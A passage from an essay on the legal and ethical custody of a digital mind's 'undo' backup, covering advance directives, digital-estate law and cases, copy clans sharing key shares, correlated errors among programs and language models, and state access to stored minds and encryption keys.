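Consulting Ines's earlier self would be most useful if the edit had left her confused. Courts developed substituted judgment for people in that position, and the custodian could ask the earlier Ines instead of relying on a relative who might be wrong a third of the time. The earlier Ines could also answer questions about events that no written directive covered.

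But the edited Ines isn't confused. She can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to her, reason about it and express a choice. Scholten and colleagues favour a common test of competence that assesses these four abilities in 20 to 30 minutes.

| Standard | How it normally applies to a competent refusal | If the custodian applied it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | It doesn't apply, because Ines can decide for herself | He would weigh her contentment against what she has lost, and would probably leave her alone |
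| Substituted judgment | It doesn't apply, because nobody needs to guess what she would choose | Her present values support refusal, while her earlier self might ask for reversion |
| Supported decision-making | Ines decides, and the custodian accepts her refusal | The result is the same, after he has made sure she understands the letter and her options |

Szmukler and his colleagues have proposed also asking whether a decision fits the person's deep beliefs and values. This test wouldn't help the custodian, because Ines's refusal fits the values she has now and conflicts with the ones she edited out. He would have to choose which set to use before he could apply it.

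He would need an instruction that binds her even while she is competent to revert her against her will. The Committee leaves some room for this. It says that people should decide for themselves when an advance directive takes effect and when it ends, and that neither should depend on whether they have lost mental capacity. Ines could write that hers takes effect when a friend sends a sworn notice, and that nothing she says afterwards can cancel it.

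Scholten and colleagues doubt that the Committee can consistently allow such a directive. If everyone's present wishes always count, the edited Ines's refusal seems to cancel it. They also cite research suggesting that patients prefer self-binding directives that apply only after they have lost competence. Those patients were planning for an illness they expected to pass, and they might be grateful afterward. The edited Ines has no episode to recover from, and if the custodian reverts her, the earlier Ines will be the one who thanks him.

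A custodian who won't override her can still try to change her mind. He can read her the friend's letter again, tell her what help is needed, and play her a recording of what her earlier self said about it. Under supported decision-making, she may decline to listen, or listen to all of it and still say no.

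## Access to stored data after incapacity or death

The edited Ines can refuse reversion only while she is running. Suppose a fire destroys her servers and last week's ordinary backup, but the undo copy, now two years old, survives on a storage company's machines. Restoring it would no longer end anybody's life, which removes the main objection to using it. But the company still has to decide whose request for the copy to honour.

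Lawmakers have already dealt with the similar problem of who may access email and photographs that a company holds for someone who has died or lost capacity. The existing rules assume a human user, so a legislature would have to recognise Ines as a person who can have an account and leave an estate before the rules could apply. Suppose a legislature has done that and left the rest of its law on digital estates unchanged.

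### Whose instructions come first

Most American states have adopted a version of the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015). It covers companies that store people's data and four kinds of people who may act for a user: executors, agents under a power of attorney, trustees and conservators. The drafters meant "digital asset" to include types of electronic records "yet to be invented", so a digital mind's backup could qualify.

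The act ranks the instructions a user might leave:

1. A choice in the company's own online tool, such as Google's Inactive Account Manager, comes first if the user can change it at any time.
2. A will, trust, power of attorney or other record comes next.
3. The company's terms of service apply if the user left no instructions. If the terms don't cover the matter, the act supplies default rules.

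The commission regards an online tool as the clearest evidence of what someone wants for a particular account. That makes sense for most people, but it could defeat Ines's plans. Before the edit, she might carefully write a trust specifying when the company should release her undo copy. The edited Ines could easily override it by choosing "disclose to nobody" on the company's settings page. Ines couldn't prevent this by using the tool first, because its instructions take priority only if she remains free to change them.

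Terms of service often determine who can access a person's data after incapacity or death. Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe (2026) write in *The Unfinished Digital Estate*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, that most people never set up the online tools, which companies often make hard to find in their settings, or mention digital accounts in their estate plans. Peacock writes in *When the Dead Text Back* that most Americans die without a will and that terms of service usually favour the company that wrote them.

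### Why an email gets more protection than a mind

The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law from 1986, generally bars companies that serve the public from revealing the content of a stored message without the consent of its sender or recipient. They may disclose other records, such as who wrote to whom and when, to anyone except the government. The uniform act also separates content from other records, and calls the list of correspondents, addresses and times a "catalogue".

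The Uniform Law Commission's first version of the Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (UFADAA), from 2014, would have let anyone with access to a person's paper mail read their email too. Technology companies and privacy advocates opposed it, and the commission's *RUFADAA vs. UFADAA* describes default privacy for messages as one of the main changes in the revised act.

| Who asks | Catalogue and other stored files | Content of messages |
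|---|---|---|
| Executor | Yes, unless the user or a court forbids it | Only if the user consented or a court orders it |
| Agent under a power of attorney | Yes, unless the user or a court forbids it | Only if the power expressly includes it |
| Trustee who opened the account | Yes | Yes |
| Trustee who took over the user's account | Yes, unless the user, the trust or a court forbids it | Only if the trust includes consent |
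| Conservator | Only with a court order covering digital assets | Only if the court specifically grants it |

Conservators face the strictest rules because the person they act for is alive and may still want privacy. A trustee who opened the account gets access most easily, since the law treats the trustee as the account's user. Ines could therefore have her trustee open the storage account before the edit and deposit the copy there, so that the edited Ines would have no account settings to change.

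If Ines stores the copy in her own account, the act protects it poorly. Its definition of content covers messages that a user sent or received. In one of the commission's examples, an executor can obtain a dead person's photographs from a cloud account without showing that the person consented. An undo copy looks more like those photographs than like an email. Ines's executor would therefore need her consent to read a message from her friend, but could obtain a file containing her memories of all that friend's messages without it.

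Encryption would keep out a prying executor, but also an honest one who doesn't have the key. The law firm Noerr gives a similar warning about inherited cryptocurrency in *"Unrestricted active and continued use" of social media accounts by heirs* (2025).

### John Ajemian's email

John Ajemian died in a bicycle accident in August 2006, aged 43. He left no will and no instructions about his Yahoo email account. His brother Robert said he had forgotten the password. Robert and their sister Marianne became the estate's representatives and asked Yahoo for the messages. After they obtained a court order, Yahoo gave them a list of senders, recipients and times, but maintained that federal law prohibited it from releasing the messages themselves.

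The case reached the highest court in Massachusetts, where Justice Lenk (2017) wrote the main opinion in *Marianne Ajemian, coadministrator, & another vs. Yahoo!, Inc*. The siblings were not John's agents, because an agent answers to the person they represent and the siblings answered to the probate court. But they could consent to disclosure on his behalf. Lenk rejected Yahoo's argument that only a living user could consent, reasoning that estate representatives already make many such decisions for the dead, including whether to release medical information, and that Congress had shown no intention of changing this for email.

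The decision allowed Yahoo to release the messages but didn't require it to. Yahoo also relied on its terms of service, which let it close an account and discard the contents "for any reason", including lack of use. The court sent the dispute over the terms back to the probate judge because Yahoo had not shown that John ever agreed to them. Chief Justice Gants would have ordered disclosure immediately, as John had already been dead for 11 years. He thought the terms could not be read to let Yahoo destroy messages after the family had sued for them, and he objected that more litigation would be a "financial pinprick" to Yahoo but a heavy burden on an estate. The Harvard Law Review's *Estate Planning — Digital Inheritance* (2018) notes that the US Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2018.

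A clause like Yahoo's would be dangerous for Ines. An undo copy is supposed to sit untouched for years, so a company could easily decide that nobody was using the account.

### The Facebook account that passed to the parents

German judges gave heirs a much stronger right. *Digitaler Nachlass* (2018), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court (the BGH), concerned a 15-year-old girl killed by an underground train in 2012. Her parents wanted to know whether she had intended to die, and they needed evidence to defend themselves against the train driver's claim for damages. Her mother had her Facebook password, but it no longer worked because the company had turned the account into a memorial page.

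The court held that the girl's contract with Facebook had passed to her heirs, who could demand access just as she could have. Facebook's rules on memorial pages had never become part of the contract, since they appeared only in its help section. They would have been invalid anyway, because they took away the main thing the contract provided and would create a "data graveyard" that only Facebook could enter. DW's *German court says parents can inherit Facebook data* (2018) reports that the presiding judge compared such data to books and letters, which also go to the heirs.

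Facebook argued that this would betray the girl's friends, who had written to her in confidence. The judges answered that a sender addresses a message to an account and, like someone who mails a letter, can't control who eventually reads it.

Facebook then gave the parents a USB stick holding a 14,000-page PDF. According to *Federal Supreme Court* (Henrich, 2020), the BGH ruled that this was not access. The parents had to be able to move around the account as their daughter had, although they could not post or send messages from it. In December 2024, an appeal court in Oldenburg went further in a case about a talent-show winner's Instagram account. Noerr reports that his widow won the right to keep using the account actively because he had not expressly excluded this.

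If an account holds a stored mind, looking at the account could mean only reading a file, while using it could mean waking a person. Under the 2020 ruling, Ines's heirs might be able to inspect her copy but not run it. The Oldenburg ruling might let them run it whenever they liked, unless she had forbidden it.

The 2018 judgment also makes an exception for contracts whose service is so personal that providing it to someone else would change its nature. These contracts do not pass to heirs. The court gave the example of a doctor's contract to treat a patient. Storage is the same for every customer, so Ines's heirs would probably inherit that part of her contract. But restoration might involve testing her memories and helping her adjust to the missing two years, which is closer to medical care. If a court applied the exception to restoration, her heirs would get the file, but her right to be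 restored would end at her death, when she would need it.

### Is the copy property?

Neither case settled whether a digital file is property in its own right. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: physical things, and rights that can be enforced in court, such as debts. The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which took effect on December 2 that year, provides that a digital thing can be property even if it fits neither category. It applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

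The act doesn't list which digital things qualify. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* gives crypto-tokens as the main example and leaves room for others. A note by the European Audiovisual Observatory includes exclusive control and rivalrousness among the characteristics courts look for. Lawyers usually call a thing rivalrous if one person's use of it interferes with another's. A crypto-token meets this test because its owner can't spend it twice. An undo copy probably fails because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. A copy that exists only inside one sealed device would be more likely to pass.

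Ines might want her copy to qualify as property, because an owner can sue a thief and get a court order against a careless storage company. But SHMA's *Property Digital Assets Act 2025 explained* notes that property status also matters for paying creditors and for inheritance. If Ines died in debt, her creditors could argue that the executor should sell the copy, and the highest bidder might well be someone who wanted to interrogate her.

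Inheritance causes problems even without debts. If Ines leaves everything equally to three friends, each might ask for a duplicate of the file, and her earlier self could be restored three times. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) cited a rule that keeps a dead person's private papers in common ownership instead of dividing them among the heirs. That would prevent the duplicates, but one friend could then hold up a restoration by refusing to agree.

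### After the fire

Suppose Ines was once human and her brother is her only heir. She never used the storage company's online tool or made a will. To obtain the copy as her executor under the uniform act, he must send the company a written request, proof of his appointment and a death certificate.

The official who issues the certificate must decide whether Ines is dead or only incapacitated. This is hard because her machine has burned, but she could be awake again by the end of the week. If she is declared dead, her brother takes charge of the estate. If she is declared incapacitated, authority goes to the friend she chose in a durable power of attorney, or to a conservator if a court appoints one. In the United States, a power of attorney ends at death, so declaring her dead would also end her friend's authority. German law allows powers that continue after death, and Noerr recommends them.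 Flanagan and colleagues want standards bodies to design reliable ways of verifying death and incapacity. Digital minds would need a third status, for someone who has stopped running but can be restarted.

The company has 60 days to comply once it has the documents. It can either give access to the account or send a copy of the file, so Ines's brother might receive a file he can't run.

If an accident left Ines running but confused, she could block her own agent's request by continuing to log in. The company may refuse a request if it knows that someone has lawfully used the account since the request arrived. This rule protects a healthy user from a scheming relative, but it could also keep a confused user from getting help.

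### Heirs who gain by waiting

Suppose Ines's brother gets both the file and the key. Her estate is worth $600,000, and new hardware would cost $30,000. If he restores her, she will reasonably ask for the rest of her money back, whereas he keeps all of it if he leaves the file in a drawer. American law generally prevents killers from inheriting from their victims, but he hasn't killed anyone by leaving an inherited file alone.

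He could do this without being wicked. The edited Ines often said she didn't want the old copy restored, and he can quote her truthfully. But she was refusing to give up her own life for her earlier self, and her life has since ended. She may never have considered whether, once she was gone, she would want her earlier self restored rather than nobody.

A professional executor would have no inheritance at stake but might reach the same result. An executor usually collects the dead person's property, pays the debts and distributes the rest. Restoring Ines would mean spending the heirs' money to create a claim against them. The uniform act also lets an executor ask a company to close an account, if this is consistent with the executor's duties, and cancelling the storage fee could seem a sensible saving. Peacock discusses a proposed right to have a dead person's data deleted within twelve months,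 which would protect people from unwanted chatbots but could give Ines's executor another way to prevent her restoration.

A better rule would bar inheritance while a usable copy exists and restoration is practical. Courts have traditionally waited seven years before presuming a missing person dead, and they could hold a stored person's estate for a similar period. Someone who inherits nothing should decide whether to restore the person.

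An old friend who misses the earlier Ines would be biased towards restoring her. That bias is less worrying after a fire, because no running Ines would lose her life. The restored Ines might be unhappy to find that two years had gone and that she still missed her friends. But she could make the edit again or decide not to continue, whereas she could do nothing about a decision to delete her.

### What an advance instruction should say

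Ines should write her instructions before the edit and cover at least these points:

- **What has to happen first.** Her machine has been silent for 14 days, for example, and two named people have confirmed that no running version or newer backup survives.
- **Which copy to use.** The newest working backup should come first, with the undo copy as a last resort. A newer backup would restore the edited Ines, so using it would not reverse the edit.
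- **Who may obtain the file, read it and run it.** She should give or refuse consent for each separately, and state whether an heir may ever run her.
- **Who decides.** She should name a substitute too, and exclude anyone who would gain from her absence.
- **Where the keys are,** or who knows how to find them.
- **What happens to her money.** The executor should pay for storage and restoration before giving anything to the heirs, and she should say how long they must wait and how much she gets back.
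- **What nobody may do in the meantime,** such as close the account, sell the copy or make duplicates.
- **What to tell her when she wakes,** starting with the fire and the missing two years.

Ines should also ask the companies that hold her other accounts how she would get back into them. The uniform act forbids using a fiduciary's authority to impersonate the user. If she were restored and logged in to her old email with her brother's help, she would say she was the user, but the company might disagree.

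Even a complete instruction may not stop the storage company from deleting the copy. The uniform act lets a user's specific directions about disclosure override ordinary terms of service, but the company keeps its other rights under those terms. Ines therefore needs a signed contract in which the company gives up any right to delete the copy for lack of use. She also needs a duplicate with a second company in case the first breaks the contract.

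## Copies of one mind holding each other's backups

A storage company can keep a duplicate of Ines's undo copy safe, but another copy of Ines would also know what she hoped the edit would do. If she had duplicated herself some years before the edit, she and the other copies would remember the same friends and could look after each other's backups.

### Copy clans

A copy clan is all the copies descended from one original mind. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or even an identical twin. He forecasts that clans will raise money together, answer for their members' debts, negotiate with employers and act as political blocs. He told Cerullo, in *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book*, that most ems would come from the few hundred biggest clans, because competition would favour copies of the most productive people.

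Hanson also thinks an em economy would favour personalities that are good at governing copies of themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a moral reason for treating a clan as a unit. The law holds people responsible for what they did decades ago, and two recent copies may resemble each other more than a person resembles his younger self, so the copies might share some rights and responsibilities.

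A clan is still a group of separate people. In Hanson's account, a new copy starts with the same memories and habits as the original, but their experiences differ from then on.

### Six Ineses with thirty shares

Suppose six copies of Ines are running. One of them, who separated from the others three years ago, will edit herself. Each copy encrypts her backup and divides the key among the other five, so that any three of them together can open the backup. Each copy therefore holds one share of each of the other five keys and none of her own.

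The other five copies remember Ines's old friends and still care about them. Relatives often mispredict a patient's wishes because they assume the patient is like them. A copy who assumed this about the earlier Ines would be much more likely to be right, at least soon after the copying. Nobody knows how quickly that advantage would fade.

The copies are also running, so one of them could notice if a trustee failed to act and hire a lawyer for the stored Ines, who can't do either herself.

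Each copy has a reason to behave well, because the others hold her backup too. An Ines who sold a share or ignored a request for help could expect the same treatment later. This incentive is weak for a copy who never plans to edit herself, so the shares should also unlock everyone's ordinary backups, which any of them might need after a fire. The arrangement also works poorly if the clan splits into two groups of three. Each group could then open all of its opponents' backups but none of its own, since each member's own group would hold only two of the three shares needed to open hers.

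DataPacRat's *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015) describes a similar arrangement in the form of a fictional contract from 2040, under which anyone may run a copy of a man called LoadBear. Someone who no longer wants a copy is supposed to pause and store it, or pass it to a third party such as the network that the LoadBears run for themselves. The contract treats rolling a copy back to an earlier state as much the same as deleting him, so it requires his prior consent. It doesn't specify whether consent given before an edit would still count if he objected afterwards, a question Ines's custodians would also face.

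LoadBear is also unlikely to accept an irreversible upgrade unless he can first split into two copies, one with the upgrade and one without. Ines's clan gives her the same protection. When the old friend's letter arrives, an unedited Ines, with all the old memories and affection, could go and help at once, and nobody would have to stop the edited Ines. That removes one of the best reasons for reverting her. But helping would interrupt the unedited Ines's own life, and she may reasonably feel that she didn't agree to be the one who always helps.

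### One trick for five custodians

Bostrom and Shulman's warning about attacks on a copy clan applies to this arrangement. A thief who stole one running Ines could try lies on her, rewinding her after each failure, until a lie persuaded her to give up her shares. The thief could then tell the same lie to the other copies. If two friends, a lawyer, a psychologist and a judge held the shares instead, the thief would probably need three different lies to get three shares.

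The edited Ines remembers caring about those friends, so she has a good idea of which arguments would persuade the other copies to destroy their shares, and she wouldn't need to steal anything.

Copies also share any secret they learned before they separated. The fictional LoadBear invented a password for recognising himself, but it became useless when he let anyone download his mind. Ines's copies should choose their passwords after they are copied and generate their key shares on separate devices.

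For a 3-of-5 panel whose holders fail independently, the earlier calculation put the chance of misuse at 0.86%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that one lie, software fault or shared weakness corrupts all five at once. The total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 · 0.00856 = 0.0581

or about 5.8%, nearly seven times as high. If the common cause makes the holders lose their shares instead, the chance of losing the key rises by the same amount. Adding more copies hardly helps, because even a panel of 23 would face the same 5% risk from the common cause.

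### How often independent minds make the same mistake

The 5% figure is an illustration, since there are no groups of copied minds to measure. But researchers have measured how often separately written programs fail together, and the results are discouraging even when different people wrote the programs.

Engineers once hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and using the answer most of the programs gave. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with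 those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the students had to detect whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one checked whether the angle at a chosen point was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all affected programs from both universities, so the students hadn't simply picked them up from the same teachers.

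The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the voting method criticised it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of inaccuracy. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the same specification, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Forty-eight programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, against about 115 expected by chance. Many had made the same mistake about the smallest circle that contains three points. Using agents from different companies, or different programming languages, did not eliminate the shared failures.

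Voting still helped. Programs failed an average of 387 times on their own, but groups of three that decided by majority vote failed an average of only 131 times. A panel of Ineses could likewise be much safer than one Ines, but still much less safe than the simple calculation suggests.

Language models also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies.

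Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If n judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The same correlation would make five Ineses worth about two people.

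These studies used questions with accepted answers, whereas people may never agree on whether Ines's edit was a mistake. But Ines's copies share nearly all of their history, unlike the programmers and models in the studies, so the copies' errors are likely to be more alike.

### What the other copies stand to gain

Ines's copies could also agree on a bad decision because it suits them. The unedited copies may miss the edited one, who used to reminisce with them about the old friends and now politely changes the subject. They may also see her edit as a judgment on the attachment they chose to keep.

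Copies may also have money at stake. Hanson expects clans to advertise their members' shared traits. If employers hire Ineses because Ineses are loyal, the others could lose work when one ignores a friend in trouble. In LoadBear's fictional world, a clan normally takes financial responsibility for every copy, so its members have even more reason to keep an unusual one in line. If they held her backup, they could threaten to revert her, just as a guardian could, and they might never need to do it. A clan can be a copy's employer, friends and family at once, and Bostrom and Shulman list pressure from all three among the ways that people might end up with harmful changes to their minds.

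Copies who have made the same edit would be biased the other way. Like her, they no longer care about the old friends, so the letter would not move them either. Restoring her attachment would imply that their own edits might be mistakes, and could set a precedent for reverting them. If all five custodians make the same edit within a year, they may never open the backup, even though no share has been stolen or lost.

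Outsiders would have reason to be suspicious of any clan of copies that judged its own members. Hanson writes at Overcoming Bias that copies would have even stronger reasons than relatives to cooperate, and that firms and cities of emulated minds would therefore watch for nepotism and avoid depending too much on one clan. A court could reasonably take the same precautions.

### Mixed panels, older copies and recusal

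The obvious remedy is to give outsiders some of the shares. Suppose each holder still has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, and the 5% common cause affects only the copies.

| Copies among the five holders | Chance that at least three holders are corrupt |
|---|---|
| 3, 4 or 5 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| None | 0.9% |

Reducing the number of copies holding shares from three to two helps most, because a lie that fools every copy of Ines then leaves the thief one share short. Two copies also can't block a restoration if all three outsiders support it. The outsiders need to differ from each other as well, since one lie could fool three copies of the same psychologist.

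Choosing different kinds of custodian gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two language models accept the same false statement. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another way of reading the models' internal states.

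Their formula explains why. If two custodians are each wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability

p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each custodian has a 10% error rate, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both err from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each custodian's error rate to 7% lowers that chance to 2.8%. Ines should therefore not replace a perceptive copy with a more error-prone stranger merely because the stranger is different.

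Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer. They showed each model a statement and its opposite. If two models accepted both, they had certainly made the same mistake. Ines's panel could ask each custodian in March whether the earlier Ines would want the edit reversed, and in April whether she would want it left alone. Custodians who said yes both times would be agreeing with whoever was asking. The check would miss custodians who shared a firm but mistaken opinion.

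Ines could also choose copies from different dates. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to archive themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, so she would have plenty to choose from. A copy from before she met the old friends would have no attachment to defend. But that copy couldn't say how much the attachment had mattered, and would still have any weakness that dates from childhood. It would also wake up years after it was archived and only then learn that it had been given a job.

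The opposite approach is to stop the custodians from changing. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes replacing copies after a short time with fresh copies of the same saved state, so that their values can't drift. Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values don't guarantee good coordination, and that finding and correcting differences could be expensive. For Ines, refreshing the custodians would preserve their understanding of her earlier self and ensure that none had made the same edit. But it would make them as alike as possible, so anything that fooled one would fool them all. It would also require ending each custodian after her shift, which is a lot to ask for the sake of one backup.

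Recusal deals with conflicts that someone can identify in advance. A copy who has made the same edit, or whose income depends on what the edited Ines does, should not vote. If two of the five holders stepped aside without substitutes, one lost share among the other three would stop the panel from acting, much as one lost key ruined the cryptographers' election. So Ines needs substitutes from outside the clan.

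Applied strictly, this rule might exclude every copy, because each has some stake in how an Ines should live. The copies could still give evidence by telling the outsiders what the old friends meant to her and what she feared about the edit, and the edited Ines could respond. Two copies could also hold shares, as long as neither has made the edit and both have said what they stand to gain or lose.

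## The state as custodian and the danger of forced reversion

A digital mind with no savings and no close friends couldn't use most of the arrangements described so far. Escrow agents and trusts require money, and a panel needs several people who care what happens to the mind. The state could keep an undo copy for anyone who asked, much as it already registers births and deaths.

### What a public custodian could do

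Free storage would protect the copy if the edited Ines stopped paying for it, but it could be expensive for the state. Bostrom and Shulman point out that digital minds could reproduce so quickly that a universal safety net would soon require limits on reproduction. Someone who duplicated herself 10,000 times over a weekend could give the public archive 10,000 more files to store. The state might have to guarantee one undo copy per person and charge for the rest.

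Some minds would need public custody because their makers have a conflict of interest. Bostrom and Shulman think society may owe compensation to early AI systems that it restricts for public safety, and that saving copies of them would let society compensate them later. If the developer owes some of that compensation, it shouldn't hold the only copy.

The state could also supervise private custodians. Because a host could secretly copy, imprison or kill a mind inside a computer, Bostrom and Shulman suggest a counterpart to child protection services. They describe a digital inspector that would have full access to a private machine, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of everything else. Its code could be public. Such an inspector could tell Ines whether her storage company had been waking her, without revealing her memories. The government would still decide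 what the inspector looks for, and could expand that list later.

Finally, the state could take over when a private custodian fails, as regulators do with a failed bank. If Ines's escrow agent resigned and no other company would take the copy, a public archive could accept it.

The state can do all of this without being able to run Ines. It can store an encrypted file while other people hold the key. But it can also change the rules for its own archive and order other people to hand over keys.

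### Kept for one purpose, used for another

In 2001, police in Sheffield took fingerprints and DNA samples from a child known as S. and a man named Michael Marper. Neither was convicted, but British law let the police keep the material forever. The government argued in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2008, that storage alone did them no harm because a DNA profile was only a sequence of numbers, like a bar code.

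The judges disagreed and held that storing data about someone's private life interferes with it, even if nobody uses the data. They also thought it reasonable to worry about uses that nobody could yet predict. The government had already admitted that police sometimes searched the profiles for suspects' relatives and that a profile could suggest someone's ethnic origin, neither of which required a new sample.

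The government's best argument was that the database solved crimes. It held about 181,000 profiles that the police would have had to destroy under the law before 2001. Of these, 8,251 (4.6%) later matched material from crime scenes, in cases that included 109 murders and 116 rapes. S. and Marper replied that nobody had shown how many matches led to convictions. The court accepted that fighting crime was a legitimate aim. But it unanimously found a violation of the right to privacy, according to ECHR Blog's *DNA Retention Struck Down* (2008). It objected to keeping the DNA of unconvicted people indefinitely, regardless of their circumstances.

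A public archive of undo copies would be far more tempting to the police. It would contain witnesses to many crimes, and sooner or later a detective would ask to wake one to help solve a murder. Officials would find it hard to refuse, and granting one exception would make later requests easier to approve.

Deletion, the usual remedy for excessive storage, would harm Ines, though. According to the Council of Europe's *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, England and Wales set time limits for keeping innocent people's profiles in 2012, and the authorities destroyed the two applicants' samples. If a public archive deleted undo copies on a similar schedule, it would destroy the earlier Ines to protect her privacy. The law should instead restrict who may read or run a copy, and require the archive to transfer the copy to another custodian when the archive's authority to keep it ends.

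American courts have been more tolerant of storage. Hospitals in every state test newborns' blood for rare diseases, and some states keep what is left over. The State of Michigan (2025) says its programme saves lives and that researchers receive only samples or data with identifying details removed. Michigan Public reported that researchers pay for the samples, and that the consent form didn't mention this or that police could obtain samples in some circumstances. According to the Network for Public Health Law, Michigan says it gives samples to the police if the person, a parent or another representative consents.

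A federal judge sided with parents who sued Michigan, but an appeals court reversed him in June 2025. The appeals court said the "literal act of storing" involves no medical treatment and doesn't intrude on bodily integrity (Bloomberg Law, *Michigan’s Baby Blood Testing System Legal, Sixth Circuit Says*, 2025). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Justices Won’t Consider Michigan Newborn Blood Screening Case*, 2026). In New Jersey, where the state kept samples for 23 years, parents also worry about what else it might do with them. They filed an amended complaint two months after a judge dismissed their first lawsuit (DiFilippo, *Parents renew challenge of NJ’s practice of storing baby blood spots*, 2025).

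These cases concern blood, and the Michigan samples mostly went to medical research, which many parents might have agreed to if asked. But if courts treated an undo copy the same way, Ines could have trouble objecting until somebody ran it.

### Orders to whoever holds the key

A government doesn't have to store anything itself if it can give orders to the companies that do. In January 2026, Forbes revealed that Microsoft had given the FBI recovery keys for three encrypted laptops under a search warrant in a case about alleged fraud in Guam's pandemic unemployment programme. Microsoft complied on February 10, 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI*, which describes this as the first known case of its kind.

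BitLocker, the encryption software on the laptops, comes with Windows. Microsoft's *Back Up Your BitLocker Recovery Key* explains that in most situations Windows backs up the recovery key automatically, typically to the user's Microsoft account. This lets people who forget a password open their files, but it also lets Microsoft open them. The company told Forbes that it receives about 20 requests for keys a year. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026) adds that Microsoft can't fulfil many of them because those users never uploaded their keys. The article also cites a 2025 court document in which a forensic expert at another federal agency said the agency had no tools that could break BitLocker.

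Twenty requests a year is very few for software on so many computers, and the Guam investigators had a valid warrant. Still, whether the police could read a disk might depend on a default setting its owner had never noticed. If Ines's hosting company automatically saved a spare key to her undo copy, a court could demand that key, and so could a criminal who forged a convincing police request, a danger the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out after the Guam case.

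Apple's Advanced Data Protection setting keeps the keys to most of a user's cloud data on the user's devices, so Apple can't hand those keys over. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to maintain a way into that data for users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The order was a "technical capability notice", which requires a company to remain able to help investigators. Apple withdrew the setting from Britain the next month.

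The Financial Times reported that the government later replaced the order with one aimed at British users. Apple's first legal challenge ended in October 2025. Liberty (2026), a civil rights group with its own case against the notices, announced in August that Apple had brought a second challenge. On November 19, 2026, a tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, which ministers had refused to confirm or deny for almost two years. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal will consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice is lawful. As of November 21, new British users still couldn't turn the setting on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Existing users will have to turn it off themselves to keep using their accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline.

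A government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that "the online world is no different". This is a reasonable defence of searching photographs but a poor one of searching a mind, because police with a backup could wake a person as she was two years ago and question her, which they can't do by searching her house.

The Apple case is more worrying for Ines than the Microsoft one. She can avoid Microsoft's problem by choosing a custodian that never has her key, but a government could forbid custodians from offering that service. Her custodian might also be unable to warn her, because Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* says that companies may not reveal the government notices they receive.

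### Changing a mind by order

A state with access to a digital mind's backup could read it without permission or, worse, use it to replace the person with an earlier version. Courts already allow doctors to treat some people against their will in ways that change how they think.

In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), Walter Harper, a prisoner, objected to taking antipsychotic drugs. The US Supreme Court held that a state may medicate a prisoner who has a serious mental illness if he is dangerous to himself or others and the treatment is in his medical interest. Harper argued that the state should first have to show that he was incompetent and would have agreed to the drugs if he were competent. The Court rejected this use of substituted judgment. It also held that a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official could approve the treatment without a judge, as long as none of them was currently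 treating him. Harper was entitled to a lay adviser at the hearing, but not to a lawyer.

*Sell v. United States* (2003) concerned a dentist, Charles Sell, whom prosecutors had charged with fraud and other crimes. He was too ill to stand trial, and the government wanted to medicate him so that it could try him. The Supreme Court allowed this only if four conditions are met:

1. The government has an important interest at stake, such as trying someone for a serious crime.
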